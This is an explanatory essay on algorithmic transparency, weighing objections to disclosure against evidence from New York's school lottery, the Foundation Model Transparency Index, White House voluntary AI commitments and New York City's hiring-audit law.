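# Myths about algorithmic transparency in AI and the evidence on each

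## What algorithmic transparency is and what its opponents say

Algorithmic transparency is the availability of information about an automated system to the people who use it, oversee it or are affected by its decisions. This may include the fact that the system is in use, its purpose, data, design and errors, or the reasons for a particular decision. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska coined the phrase in 2016, writing about algorithms in digital journalism. The idea dates from the 1970s, when lenders were starting to score consumers automatically and the US Congress gave rejected credit applicants a right to know why. It now extends to machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from past data and may screen job applicants, rank search results or inform parole decisions.

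Organisations that run such systems often decline to explain how the systems work. New York City's school admissions are a well-documented case, and a simple one, because the matching involves no machine learning. Each year the city assigns about 150,000 children to middle and high schools. Families rank schools, and an algorithm matches children to places using those rankings, the schools' own priorities and a random "lottery" number that breaks ties. In 2021 the lottery number began to matter far more, because the state tests that many schools used to rank applicants had been cancelled during the pandemic, and parents asked to see their children's numbers.

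The city's Department of Education refused to give parents the numbers. Amélie Marian, a computer scientist who worked with the parents, describes the dispute from their side in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023). The department said that families could not understand the numbers, which were long strings of digits and letters, and that the numbers would not show a child's chances anyway, since those depended on what other applicants chose. Parents then filed requests under the state's freedom of information law, and the department began sharing the numbers by email after the 2021 match. The following season, it showed every middle and high school applicant the number before applications were due.

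*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, by the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), cites Marian's paper for this episode but attributes the secrecy to trade secrecy and a fear that parents would game the system. Marian reports other reasons for the refusal, and the difference matters because each reason depends on different facts. Cofone and Strandburg also describe the process as still undisclosed, but New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* now gives the rule for sorting the numbers and the Python code that generates them. An admissions consultant quoted in Chalkbeat's *Middle and high school admissions season is here* (2024) praised the city for the change but wished families could have the information earlier, before a child becomes attached to a school that is out of reach.

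### Transparency, explainability and accountability

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn, in terms they understand, why a system gave an output. A system can have either transparency or explainability without the other. For example, a bank could publish every parameter of its scoring model (the numbers set during training) without helping applicants understand its decisions. It could also give each refused applicant a clear reason but not disclose its data or error rates.

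Accountability requires more than transparency. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) divides accountability into three parts, following Metcalf and colleagues: someone supplies information about the system, a forum judges that information, and consequences follow. Transparency supplies only the information. If only the developers see it, they both provide the information and judge themselves on it, and no outsider can force a change. New York's parents made progress because the freedom of information law gave them a way to apply pressure.

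People who argue about transparency often have different disclosures in mind. The review *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, more than any other principle, but the guidelines varied widely on what organisations should reveal, which could include the use of AI, source code, data, limitations and even investments. New and Castro (2018), in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, define transparency narrowly, as disclosing an algorithm's code, data or both. The definition matters because an argument against publishing source code is an argument against transparency as a whole only if transparency means publishing source code.

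### What an operator can disclose, and to whom

Algorithmic transparency can involve at least seven kinds of information and at least six audiences: the public, the decision-subject (the person whom the decision concerns), regulators, courts, auditors and competitors. Opponents' objections apply more strongly to some combinations of information and audience than to others. Below, "copying" means that a rival takes the design, and "gaming" means that people change their behaviour or data to get a better decision without becoming any more eligible for it. "Complexity" means that the recipient could not make sense of the material, "privacy" that it would expose somebody's personal records, and "missing data" that the operator may lack the records of race or sex needed to work out the figures. A dash means that none of these objections applies strongly to that disclosure.

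| Information | Public | Decision-subject | Regulator, court or auditor | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a system is in use | – | – | – | – |
| Its objective | copying (weak) | – | – | copying (weak) |
| Its training data | copying, privacy | privacy | privacy | copying, privacy |
| Its code | copying, gaming, complexity | gaming, complexity | complexity | copying |
| Its trained parameters | copying, gaming, complexity | gaming, complexity | complexity | copying |
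| Its error rates by group | missing data | missing data | missing data | missing data |
| The reasons for one decision | copying, gaming, complexity, privacy | gaming, complexity | complexity | copying, privacy |

The public column is the fullest because competitors and the people subject to the decisions can also read what is published. Regulators, courts and auditors share a column because a duty of confidence can bind all of them, so copying and gaming are risks only if the information leaks. Two of the emptier rows are based on Cofone and Strandburg's points that applicants cannot game an objective only the designer controls, and that error rates reveal neither a trade secret nor a way to cheat.

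The disclosure in each row can also be more or less detailed. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training datasets, and the EU's AI Act requires a similar summary from developers of general-purpose models, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes. Publishing a summary raises far fewer privacy problems than publishing the records themselves would.

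Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model it trained on past customers' repayments, and it turns one applicant down. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its detailed rules, Regulation B, as O'Shaughnessy described them in 2023, the bank must give the applicant its specific principal reasons, such as length of employment or the number of recent inquiries on a credit report. Under the official notes, the bank can choose these reasons by several methods, such as picking the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. According to the notes, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The bank does not have to say how each factor affected the application.

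A rival bank that got hold of this letter would learn that lenders care about steady employment, which it already knew. The copying objection therefore has almost no force here, though it has real force against posting the model's parameters online. The gaming objection does apply to the letter, because an applicant who learns that recent inquiries count against people might space out future applications without becoming any likelier to repay. It doesn't apply to giving a regulator the same list, since the regulator isn't applying for a loan. The complexity objection applies to giving the applicant a file of parameters, but not to disclosing error rates. If the model had marked as poor risks 10% of the men who went on to repay their loans and 20% of the women who did, anybody could understand those two figures. To calculate them, though, the bank would need to know which borrowers were women.

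### Where the list of "myths" comes from

Advocates of transparency often call the objections myths. *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (Hosain, Anik and colleagues, *Journal of Metaverse*, 2023), for example, has a table of myths with one-line answers, but it gives no evidence for the answers.

Only four of the table's rows concern disclosure. The other five compare machines with people on emotion, motives, impartiality, reliability and consistency. Some of those comparisons matter elsewhere, since a belief that machines are neutral may well make people less keen to inspect them, but they are not reasons for keeping a system secret. The answers in the table are also not always safer than the myths. The answer to the myth that AI has no motives is that it has a secret objective and will exploit human desires, which is a much bolder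 claim.

The four disclosure rows probably come from industry, because they match, almost phrase for phrase, the "realities" in *Overcoming AI's Transparency Paradox*, a blog post by Le and Miyara. Arize AI, which sells tools for monitoring machine-learning systems, published the post to persuade businesses to be more transparent. Le and Miyara list four misconceptions: that a company whose model proves biased will automatically lose its customers' trust; that transparency is unnecessary because organisations can regulate themselves; that a model built without protected-class data (records of traits such as race, sex or religion on which the law forbids discrimination) cannot be biased; and that transparency makes a company lose its intellectual property.

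The post supports its answers with examples and a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, in which 62% of respondents said they would place more trust in a company they saw as practising ethical AI. This is weak evidence that disclosure benefits a company, because respondents were saying what they would do, and about ethics in general. The answers in the table have even less support. To the view that transparency is not required, Hosain and colleagues reply that it makes regulation uniform and predictable. That may be true, but a company could agree and still hold that voluntary disclosure is enough. They also answer that transparency does not require disclosing intellectual property, which holds for some rows of the grid, such as error rates. It is wrong for source code, because the code is itself the intellectual property.

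The table's row on protected-class data presents access to such data as an answer, because developers who have it can better see where bias lies. Elsewhere, the need for the same data is an objection. Le and Miyara themselves report that machine-learning teams often cannot get it, which makes checking a model for bias extremely difficult. This is partly because lenders must not let traits such as sex or marital status determine a loan, and partly because ignorance leaves room for deniability. An operator can therefore truthfully say that it cannot publish error rates by race because it does not know anybody's race. Whether that excuses the operator depends on whether it could lawfully find out, or estimate the rates another way.

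### The scholarly list and the industry case

According to Cofone and Strandburg, the organisations that build or use these systems justify secrecy in three ways: people would game the system, disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and some machine-learning models are inscrutable even to experts. Of these, only trade secrecy also appears among the four disclosure rows. Cofone and Strandburg leave out the claims about self-regulation and about models that don't take race as an input, presumably because those are reasons to think disclosure unnecessary, whereas the two scholars list reasons to think it harmful or useless.

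Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations that make decisions about people act, to varying degrees, as agents of the public, but may have private reasons for withholding information from it. Secrecy that guards against cheats also hides bias, waste or a badly chosen measure. They conclude that courts and lawmakers should not take claims about gaming or trade secrets at face value, and that lopsided error rates should trigger a demand for further disclosure, which the operator could then try to rebut. They grant that disclosure sometimes has real drawbacks, but object that decision-makers cite these and leave out the benefits.

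New and Castro make the fullest case against algorithmic transparency, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. Their argument assumes that the market will usually correct flaws before a regulator could, because companies already have an incentive to use accurate models. A bank, for example, loses money when it lends to a bad risk or turns away a good one. They also argue that transparency mandates are unfair, redundant, futile and harmful.

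Opponents say transparency requirements are unfair because they hold software to a stricter standard than people. Employers do not have to publish notes on every CV they reject, even though research shows that human recruiters discriminate. Opponents argue that if a decision is important enough to need an explanation, it needs one whether a person or a machine made it. They also consider the requirements redundant, since lending law, for example, already entitles people to reasons whether or not the lender used an algorithm.

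To argue that transparency is futile, New and Castro note that when Reddit released part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what that part did. Large neural networks are even harder to interpret, they argue, since their developers often cannot explain how they reach a result. They also warn that competitors could copy disclosed algorithms, particularly in countries that do not respect intellectual property, and that people who learn the rules could manipulate search engines and social platforms. A duty to explain every output, they add, would push operators towards simpler and less accurate models, which would be undesirable in a self-driving car. Finally, they argue that transparency is only a means of preventing harm, so a law should not treat it as the goal.

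They propose "algorithmic accountability" instead, in a more modest sense than Metcalf and colleagues give the term. The operator must be able to verify that the system acts as intended and to find and fix harmful outcomes, and regulators should scale penalties to intent and injury. The Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, welcomed the report and suggested scaling the duties too. For important decisions, operators would have to provide some explanation if the algorithm is simple, and error analysis or proof of consistent procedure if it is complex.

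The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had called for companies to make their algorithms public, and the objections about copying and futility are strong against that demand. They are much weaker against the milder proposals that New and Castro also mention, such as a label like the one on food or a notice saying whether a person or an algorithm made a decision. The redundancy argument also partly supports transparency, because if lenders have long given reasons to the people they refuse, at least that kind of disclosure is practical.

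New and Castro themselves give a reason for the double standard. They observe that a loan officer handles a few applications a week, while a flawed algorithm can misjudge hundreds across a whole branch. One might reasonably ask for more evidence about the algorithm, since it can do more damage.

Amazon's experimental tool for screening CVs, Cofone and Strandburg's opening example, gives some support to both sides on the premise about incentives. Amazon's own tests showed that the tool disadvantaged women, as the premise would predict, but outsiders read about it in a Reuters report in 2018. New and Castro also say the premise fails when an error mainly harms the person judged, as with a prisoner wrongly denied parole, because the operator has little reason to fix it. In such cases, they say, transparency will probably be needed. Their main example is criminal justice, but a school system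 fits too. New York lost no revenue when a family wasted its choices on schools it could not get into, and in 2021 about 7% of the city's high school applicants, close to 5,000 children, matched with none of their choices.

Industry has also moved closer to supporting disclosure tailored to its audience than its general case against transparency suggests. The technology trade association ITI (2022) recommended that lawmakers consider the audience for each transparency requirement and exclude sensitive intellectual property and source code. It also suggested giving people enough information to understand and challenge decisions that may harm their fundamental rights.

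### Testing a claim

To judge a claim against disclosure, it helps to ask what the claim assumes, whether each assumption holds, and for which disclosures. The claim may turn out to be false, true, or true within limits. The two reasons New York gave parents are simple enough to work through.

The first claim, that families could not understand the numbers, is false because they would not have to understand the whole string. Marian worked out from parents' pooled results that the system sorts the strings from left to right, with 0 best and f worst. The first of the 32 characters therefore places a child within a sixteenth of the field, and a number beginning with 0 is in the best 6.25%. Most parents could follow that in a minute.

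The second reason is stronger, because a child's position at a school does depend on who else applies. New York City Public Schools still points out that some applicants with better numbers will take places elsewhere, and that priority groups come ahead of any lottery. But the second reason also assumes that nobody can estimate a number's standing in advance. Marian ran 1,000 simulated lotteries to check this. Among 60,000 applicants, roughly a citywide year group, a number's actual rank stayed very close to the rank predicted by its first two characters. At a school with 600 applicants, a number beginning "3a" should fall at the 23rd percentile. It fell between the 21st and 25th in 80% of the runs, and at the 18th or 28th in extreme ones. With only 100 applicants, the spread was wider. So the claim is true within limits. A lottery number can't give a family its odds at a particular school,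 but it is a good guide to where the child stands in the queue. None of this justified withholding the sorting rule, which is the same however many people apply.

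## The claim that companies disclose enough voluntarily

Companies that oppose disclosure laws often argue that they already publish what people need to know. Le and Miyara list this view as a misconception, but there is a serious case for it. A developer knows its own system better than any legislature does, and it can change what it publishes whenever the technology changes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. After two years, the index replaced more than half of its 100 questions, partly because the 2023 list missed newer topics such as synthetic training data, and a law that fixed that list in place would have become outdated just as quickly.

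Companies can also act before a law requires them to. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties for developers of foundation models took effect only in August 2025, with penalties due a year later. By the time those duties applied, seven American companies had spent two years under promises to the White House on testing and reporting, which they had agreed to start carrying out immediately.

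Defenders of self-regulation argue that companies have reason to disclose because they want to protect their reputations and keep customers. New and Castro give the example of a bank, which loses money when its model misjudges borrowers. By the same reasoning, a developer that hides its model's faults should lose business to one that doesn't.

### Private accountability where the state does not act

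In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Berkeley law professor Sonia Katyal also turns to self-regulation, but she has less faith in the market than New and Castro do. She argues that civil rights law is poorly suited to algorithms because people rarely learn that an algorithm has treated them unfairly, and its designers know far more than anyone who might sue them. Regulation could correct this, but US lawmakers were showing little interest, so she concluded that the pressure would have to come from inside the industry.

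One of Katyal's examples is Facebook. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the company sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of the groups. Facebook defended the categories at first, then removed them from housing, credit and job advertising three months later, faster than most legislatures could have acted. But the information came from journalists, not from Facebook, and in 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge alleging that another of the company's tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. The union's lawyer said plaintiffs were hard to find because "you don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

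Katyal suggests that professional bodies adopt codes of conduct and that companies write "human impact statements", modelled on environmental impact statements. Before launch, a company would identify the groups its system might affect, estimate how errors would affect each group, compare the alternatives and explain its choice. Someone other than the programmers would be responsible for compliance. However, organisations do not have to publish the European data protection assessments that partly inspired the idea.

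Katyal acknowledges that self-interest can shape what a company writes about itself, and that self-regulation alone leaves the system a black box to outsiders. Katyal's last proposal is therefore to rely on whistleblowers, who would need some legal protection from the state. Katyal also says that government intervention would be "much more effective", and so defends voluntary measures as a stopgap without claiming that they are enough. Governments have also become more active since 2019, at least in the EU and California.

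### Why silence should unravel

According to the economic theory of unravelling, customers alone might be enough to make companies disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, writing separately in 1981, argued that when sellers can prove the quality of their products, buyers will take silence as a bad sign, and disclosure will spread until almost no seller stays silent.

Suppose five firms sell products of quality 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each firm knows its own quality, while buyers know only the range. If no firm discloses, buyers assume each product is of average quality, which is 60. The firms at 80 and 100 are better than that, so they publish proof. Buyers now know that any silent firm is one of the bottom three, whose average is 40. This gives the firm at 60 a reason to disclose, which it didn't have before. Once it does, the average of the remaining two falls to 30, so the firm at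 40 discloses too. Only the worst firm stays silent, and buyers can work out that its quality is 20.

The argument is attractive because no law is needed. But it holds only under certain conditions, and small departures from them can stop the process early.

The argument requires disclosure to be a small burden. If publishing sets a firm back the equivalent of 25 points, through staff time, lawsuits or lost secrets, the firm at 100 still discloses. The other four then average 50, so the firm at 80 discloses too. But the firm at 60 would gain only 20 points over the remaining three firms' average of 40, so it keeps quiet, and so do the two below it.

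Buyers also have to be able to verify what firms disclose. If the firm at 20 can claim to be at 100 and nobody can check, sensible buyers will ignore all such claims and go back to assuming that every firm is at 60.

The argument also requires buyers to notice when a firm discloses nothing. Suppose half of them don't, and assume that a firm they know nothing about is average. Once the top three firms have disclosed, the firm at 40 does better by staying silent. Half of its buyers rate it at 60 and the more attentive half at 30, for an average of 45.

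### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

If this unravelling were happening among AI companies, most of them would disclose most things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much they disclose, and is also meant to create the reputational pressure that self-regulation relies on. When it launched in October 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the team hoped the comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve.

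The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and how the developer deals with misuse. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and could correct them or supply more information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

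| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that all 14 companies prepared |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for the other 6 |

The jump in 2024 is the best evidence in the Index for self-regulation. Within months of scoring poorly in the first round, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, though no law required it. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

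In 2025 the scores ran from 14, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. Writer and AI21 Labs, which like IBM sell mainly to businesses, scored 72 and 66, and no other company scored above 46. Companies were most secretive about what goes into their models, where they averaged about 9 points out of 34. IBM earned all 34. It was the only company to name the sources from which it licenses data, and only IBM and Writer published what their models cost to build (about $10 million for IBM's Granite 3 8B). Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

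Much of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from a change in which companies were included. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The nine companies that appeared in both editions averaged 49, five or six points lower than the year before. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the questions changed as well. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and nine were unchanged. Some of the reworked indicators were deliberately harder. Previously, a developer could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had trained for. A company could therefore publish the same information as in 2024 and lose points. How the information was collected also mattered. Anthropic and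 Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and a company that writes its own report can reveal things that researchers would not find by searching.

Wan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing answers to the questions that didn't change. OpenAI named its computing provider, Microsoft Azure, in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta still named the type of chip it used to train its model but no longer said how many. These are real reductions in disclosure regardless of how the Index is scored, but a few examples can't establish the size of the overall trend. The Index is much stronger evidence that transparency was low in 2025 than that it had fallen by 17 points.

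Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 14 of the 19 companies contacted for the 2024 edition (74%) agreed to submit a report, compared with 7 of 23 (30%) for 2025. All seven had also submitted in 2024, so half of the earlier participants did not return and no new ones joined. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another said that it did not see itself as an AI developer.

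The results for members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced AI, fit the theory especially poorly. The 2025 edition included five members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They are among the richest and most closely watched companies in the field, so reputation should matter more to them than to most. Yet all five scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that a large company wants to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gains little from a high one. In the unravelling model, by contrast, a firm that is better than buyers assume always gains by proving it.

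In July 2026, the Index's site still had no 2026 edition, which might have shown whether the EU's new duties had made a difference. The version by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is the 2025 edition with a later publication date.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

Some disclosures cost companies little. Every company in the 2025 edition published its terms of use and a log of changes to its model, and nine named their computing provider. Other disclosures could be very expensive because they expose a company to lawsuits or help its competitors. A developer that lists its training data may give evidence to the authors and publishers who are suing it, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Test results that reveal a danger could increase a company's liability if the danger becomes real. Google told the researchers that figures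 on computing power could help competitors reconstruct its methods, and Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property on 27 indicators. How far trade secrecy justifies withholding information is a separate question, but a company that believes it does will expect disclosure to harm its business.

Wan and colleagues attribute the differences between companies largely to choice, since IBM disclosed almost everything in the same market. This explanation has some merit, but IBM's $10 million model is a modest project for the field, and the researchers observe that companies are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. The companies with the most to lose from disclosure may disclose the least, which is how costly disclosure stops the process in the example of the five firms.

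Company disclosures are even weaker on verification. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, and a model may do well on a question because it has seen the answer. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked, but none made those results reproducible. Customers mostly have to trust what developers report. The Index doesn't solve this problem, because it awards points for disclosing information whether or not the information is true.

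Business buyers seem to take more notice of disclosure than consumers do. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers averaged 23. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the data and the tests, and IBM advertises its models on these grounds. The pattern roughly fits the theory, but the groups are small, and Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored 39, below Anthropic and Google, which serve consumers as well. One company that refused to submit a report argued that this sort of transparency is not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

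Consumers appear to be much less demanding. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year when, as Wan and colleagues note, it was the most valuable private company in the world. Buyers and investors did not treat its limited disclosure as a sign of a poor product.

A larger problem is that many people who need the information are not buyers. An employer chooses the software that screens job applicants, and the applicants can't switch to a more open supplier. Like the Facebook users in Katyal's example, they may not know what they have missed. Unravelling gives a vendor a reason to satisfy the employer, but not to inform the applicants.

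Voluntary disclosure can therefore be enough for a business customer that knows what to ask and can switch suppliers, at least for facts that are easy to reveal and possible to check. The claim is false for the people a system is used to evaluate, unless their interests happen to match the customer's.

### Promises to the White House

When customers don't demand disclosure, a government can ask companies to promise it. The largest trial of this approach is the set of commitments that the Biden administration first obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the commitments as voluntary and intended to last until regulation covers much the same issues.

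The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have people probe their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which would let a thief run the model), and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

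In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the wording of the original text. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became separate questions about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. The researchers counted only evidence that each company had itself published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

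The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The Frontier Model Forum's six members took the top six places. They did much better here than in the Index, probably because the commitments cover safety and public reporting but not training data and computing power, the areas where these companies disclose the least.

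The 53% figure doesn't show how many promises companies kept, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence. Some of the zeros may come from companies that protect their weights very well but prefer not to describe how. When asked about protection against theft for the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so for the first time in response to the Index.

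The scores could also be too generous, because the evidence is always the company's own account and a company may get credit for something it would have done without the promise. The comparison between companies is not quite fair either. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and some of the others largely don't develop models, so a commitment to guard model weights hardly applies to them. Vague wording also made scoring harder, since there is no obvious test of whether a company has "empowered" its trust and safety team.

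Wang and colleagues show that nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. The White House had created no way to monitor the commitments. The researchers recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business, and come with a public report, perhaps six months later, on what the company has done. Such commitments would still be voluntary, but people could tell if a company had broken them.

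### The voluntary framework of 2026

The Trump administration has also chosen voluntary measures, but their intended audience is the government. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It directs officials to design a framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models.

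The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, sets out the order's main steps. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks, and decide what result makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, none of this may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. According to another law firm, Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the framework must protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property.

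A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. It said in a post, quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

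Officials announced on 3 August that they had finished the White House's voluntary AI testing framework, but they did not release it. Sherri Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that they also had not disclosed its testing measures or when companies would start. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

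There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can break into computer systems might help an attacker, and a regulator can learn a great deal from a model without telling the public. A start date or a list of participating companies seems less likely to help an attacker. The framework may give the government better information than the 2023 commitments did, but it gives the public less to check than those commitments, which were published in full.

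In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made further promises in the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls on their models. Audits could provide some of the verification that earlier promises lacked, depending on who sees the results. The plan also calls for an independent committee of each company's board to review internal progress reports. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump described the agreement as "morally binding".

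## The claim that disclosure laws only produce paperwork

Defenders of self-regulation can respond to the weak record of voluntary disclosure by saying that laws do no better. Customers who ignore most of what companies choose to publish will probably ignore required disclosures too. Lawyers will draft the documents to reveal as little as possible, and careful companies will pay for them while careless ones skip them and hope nobody checks.

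The claim that disclosure laws produce nothing but paperwork holds only if companies can comply without revealing much, or ignore the law without consequences, and if what they do reveal does not change their conduct. Much of the best evidence for the claim comes from researchers who want stronger regulation.

### What New York requires of employers

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and it is now the best studied. The city passed it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as a program that scores CVs, to screen applicants or decide on promotions.

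*Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an alert from the law firm DLA Piper, lists employers' duties under the law. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor test the hiring tool for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and which qualities it assesses.

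The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants to advance, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 35 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a hiring process disadvantages the group with the lower rate. The tool in this example would have had to advance 40 women to reach 0.80. For a tool that scores applicants instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

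Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 complies if it has the tool audited and posts the figure on its website, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The drafters were relying on applicants to avoid such employers and on the threat of discrimination cases to make employers choose better tools.

### Silence that nobody can interpret

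In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates as job applicants would, spending up to half an hour per employer on the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

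Wright and colleagues say that nobody can tell from the outside how many of the employers that posted nothing, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. An employer may post nothing because it doesn't use such a tool, which is lawful. It may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or it may still be looking for an auditor. It may send its notices by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't submit applications. Or it may never have heard of the law, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

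The cause is the city's definition of a covered tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different duties. An employer that says it gives the program's score no more weight than the interview need not audit it. Applicants can't see how the employer weighs the score, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge what the employer says. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't require it to.

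Employers also have a reason to interpret the definition in their own favor. A low ratio on a company's website is evidence for anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, while the penalty for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues argue that discrimination cases can cost far more, though the settlement they cite, in which a tutoring company paid $365,000 over software that rejected older applicants, was smaller than that yearly maximum. But the comparison depends much more on the chance of being fined than on the size of the fine, and two years after enforcement began, researchers following the law closely knew of no enforcement actions.

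Some evidence suggests that employers were holding back bad results. Nearly all the impact ratios in the reports the students found were above 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post the results. Another employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic areas and taken it down before the students started. This doesn't prove that employers filter what they publish. The employer that removed its report, for example, may have stopped using the tool.

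The law did change some conduct. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. It is hard to say whether that helped applicants, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined the contents of the audits in a larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry survey. The law doesn't cover all such software, so this gap is open to the same doubt as the students' count.

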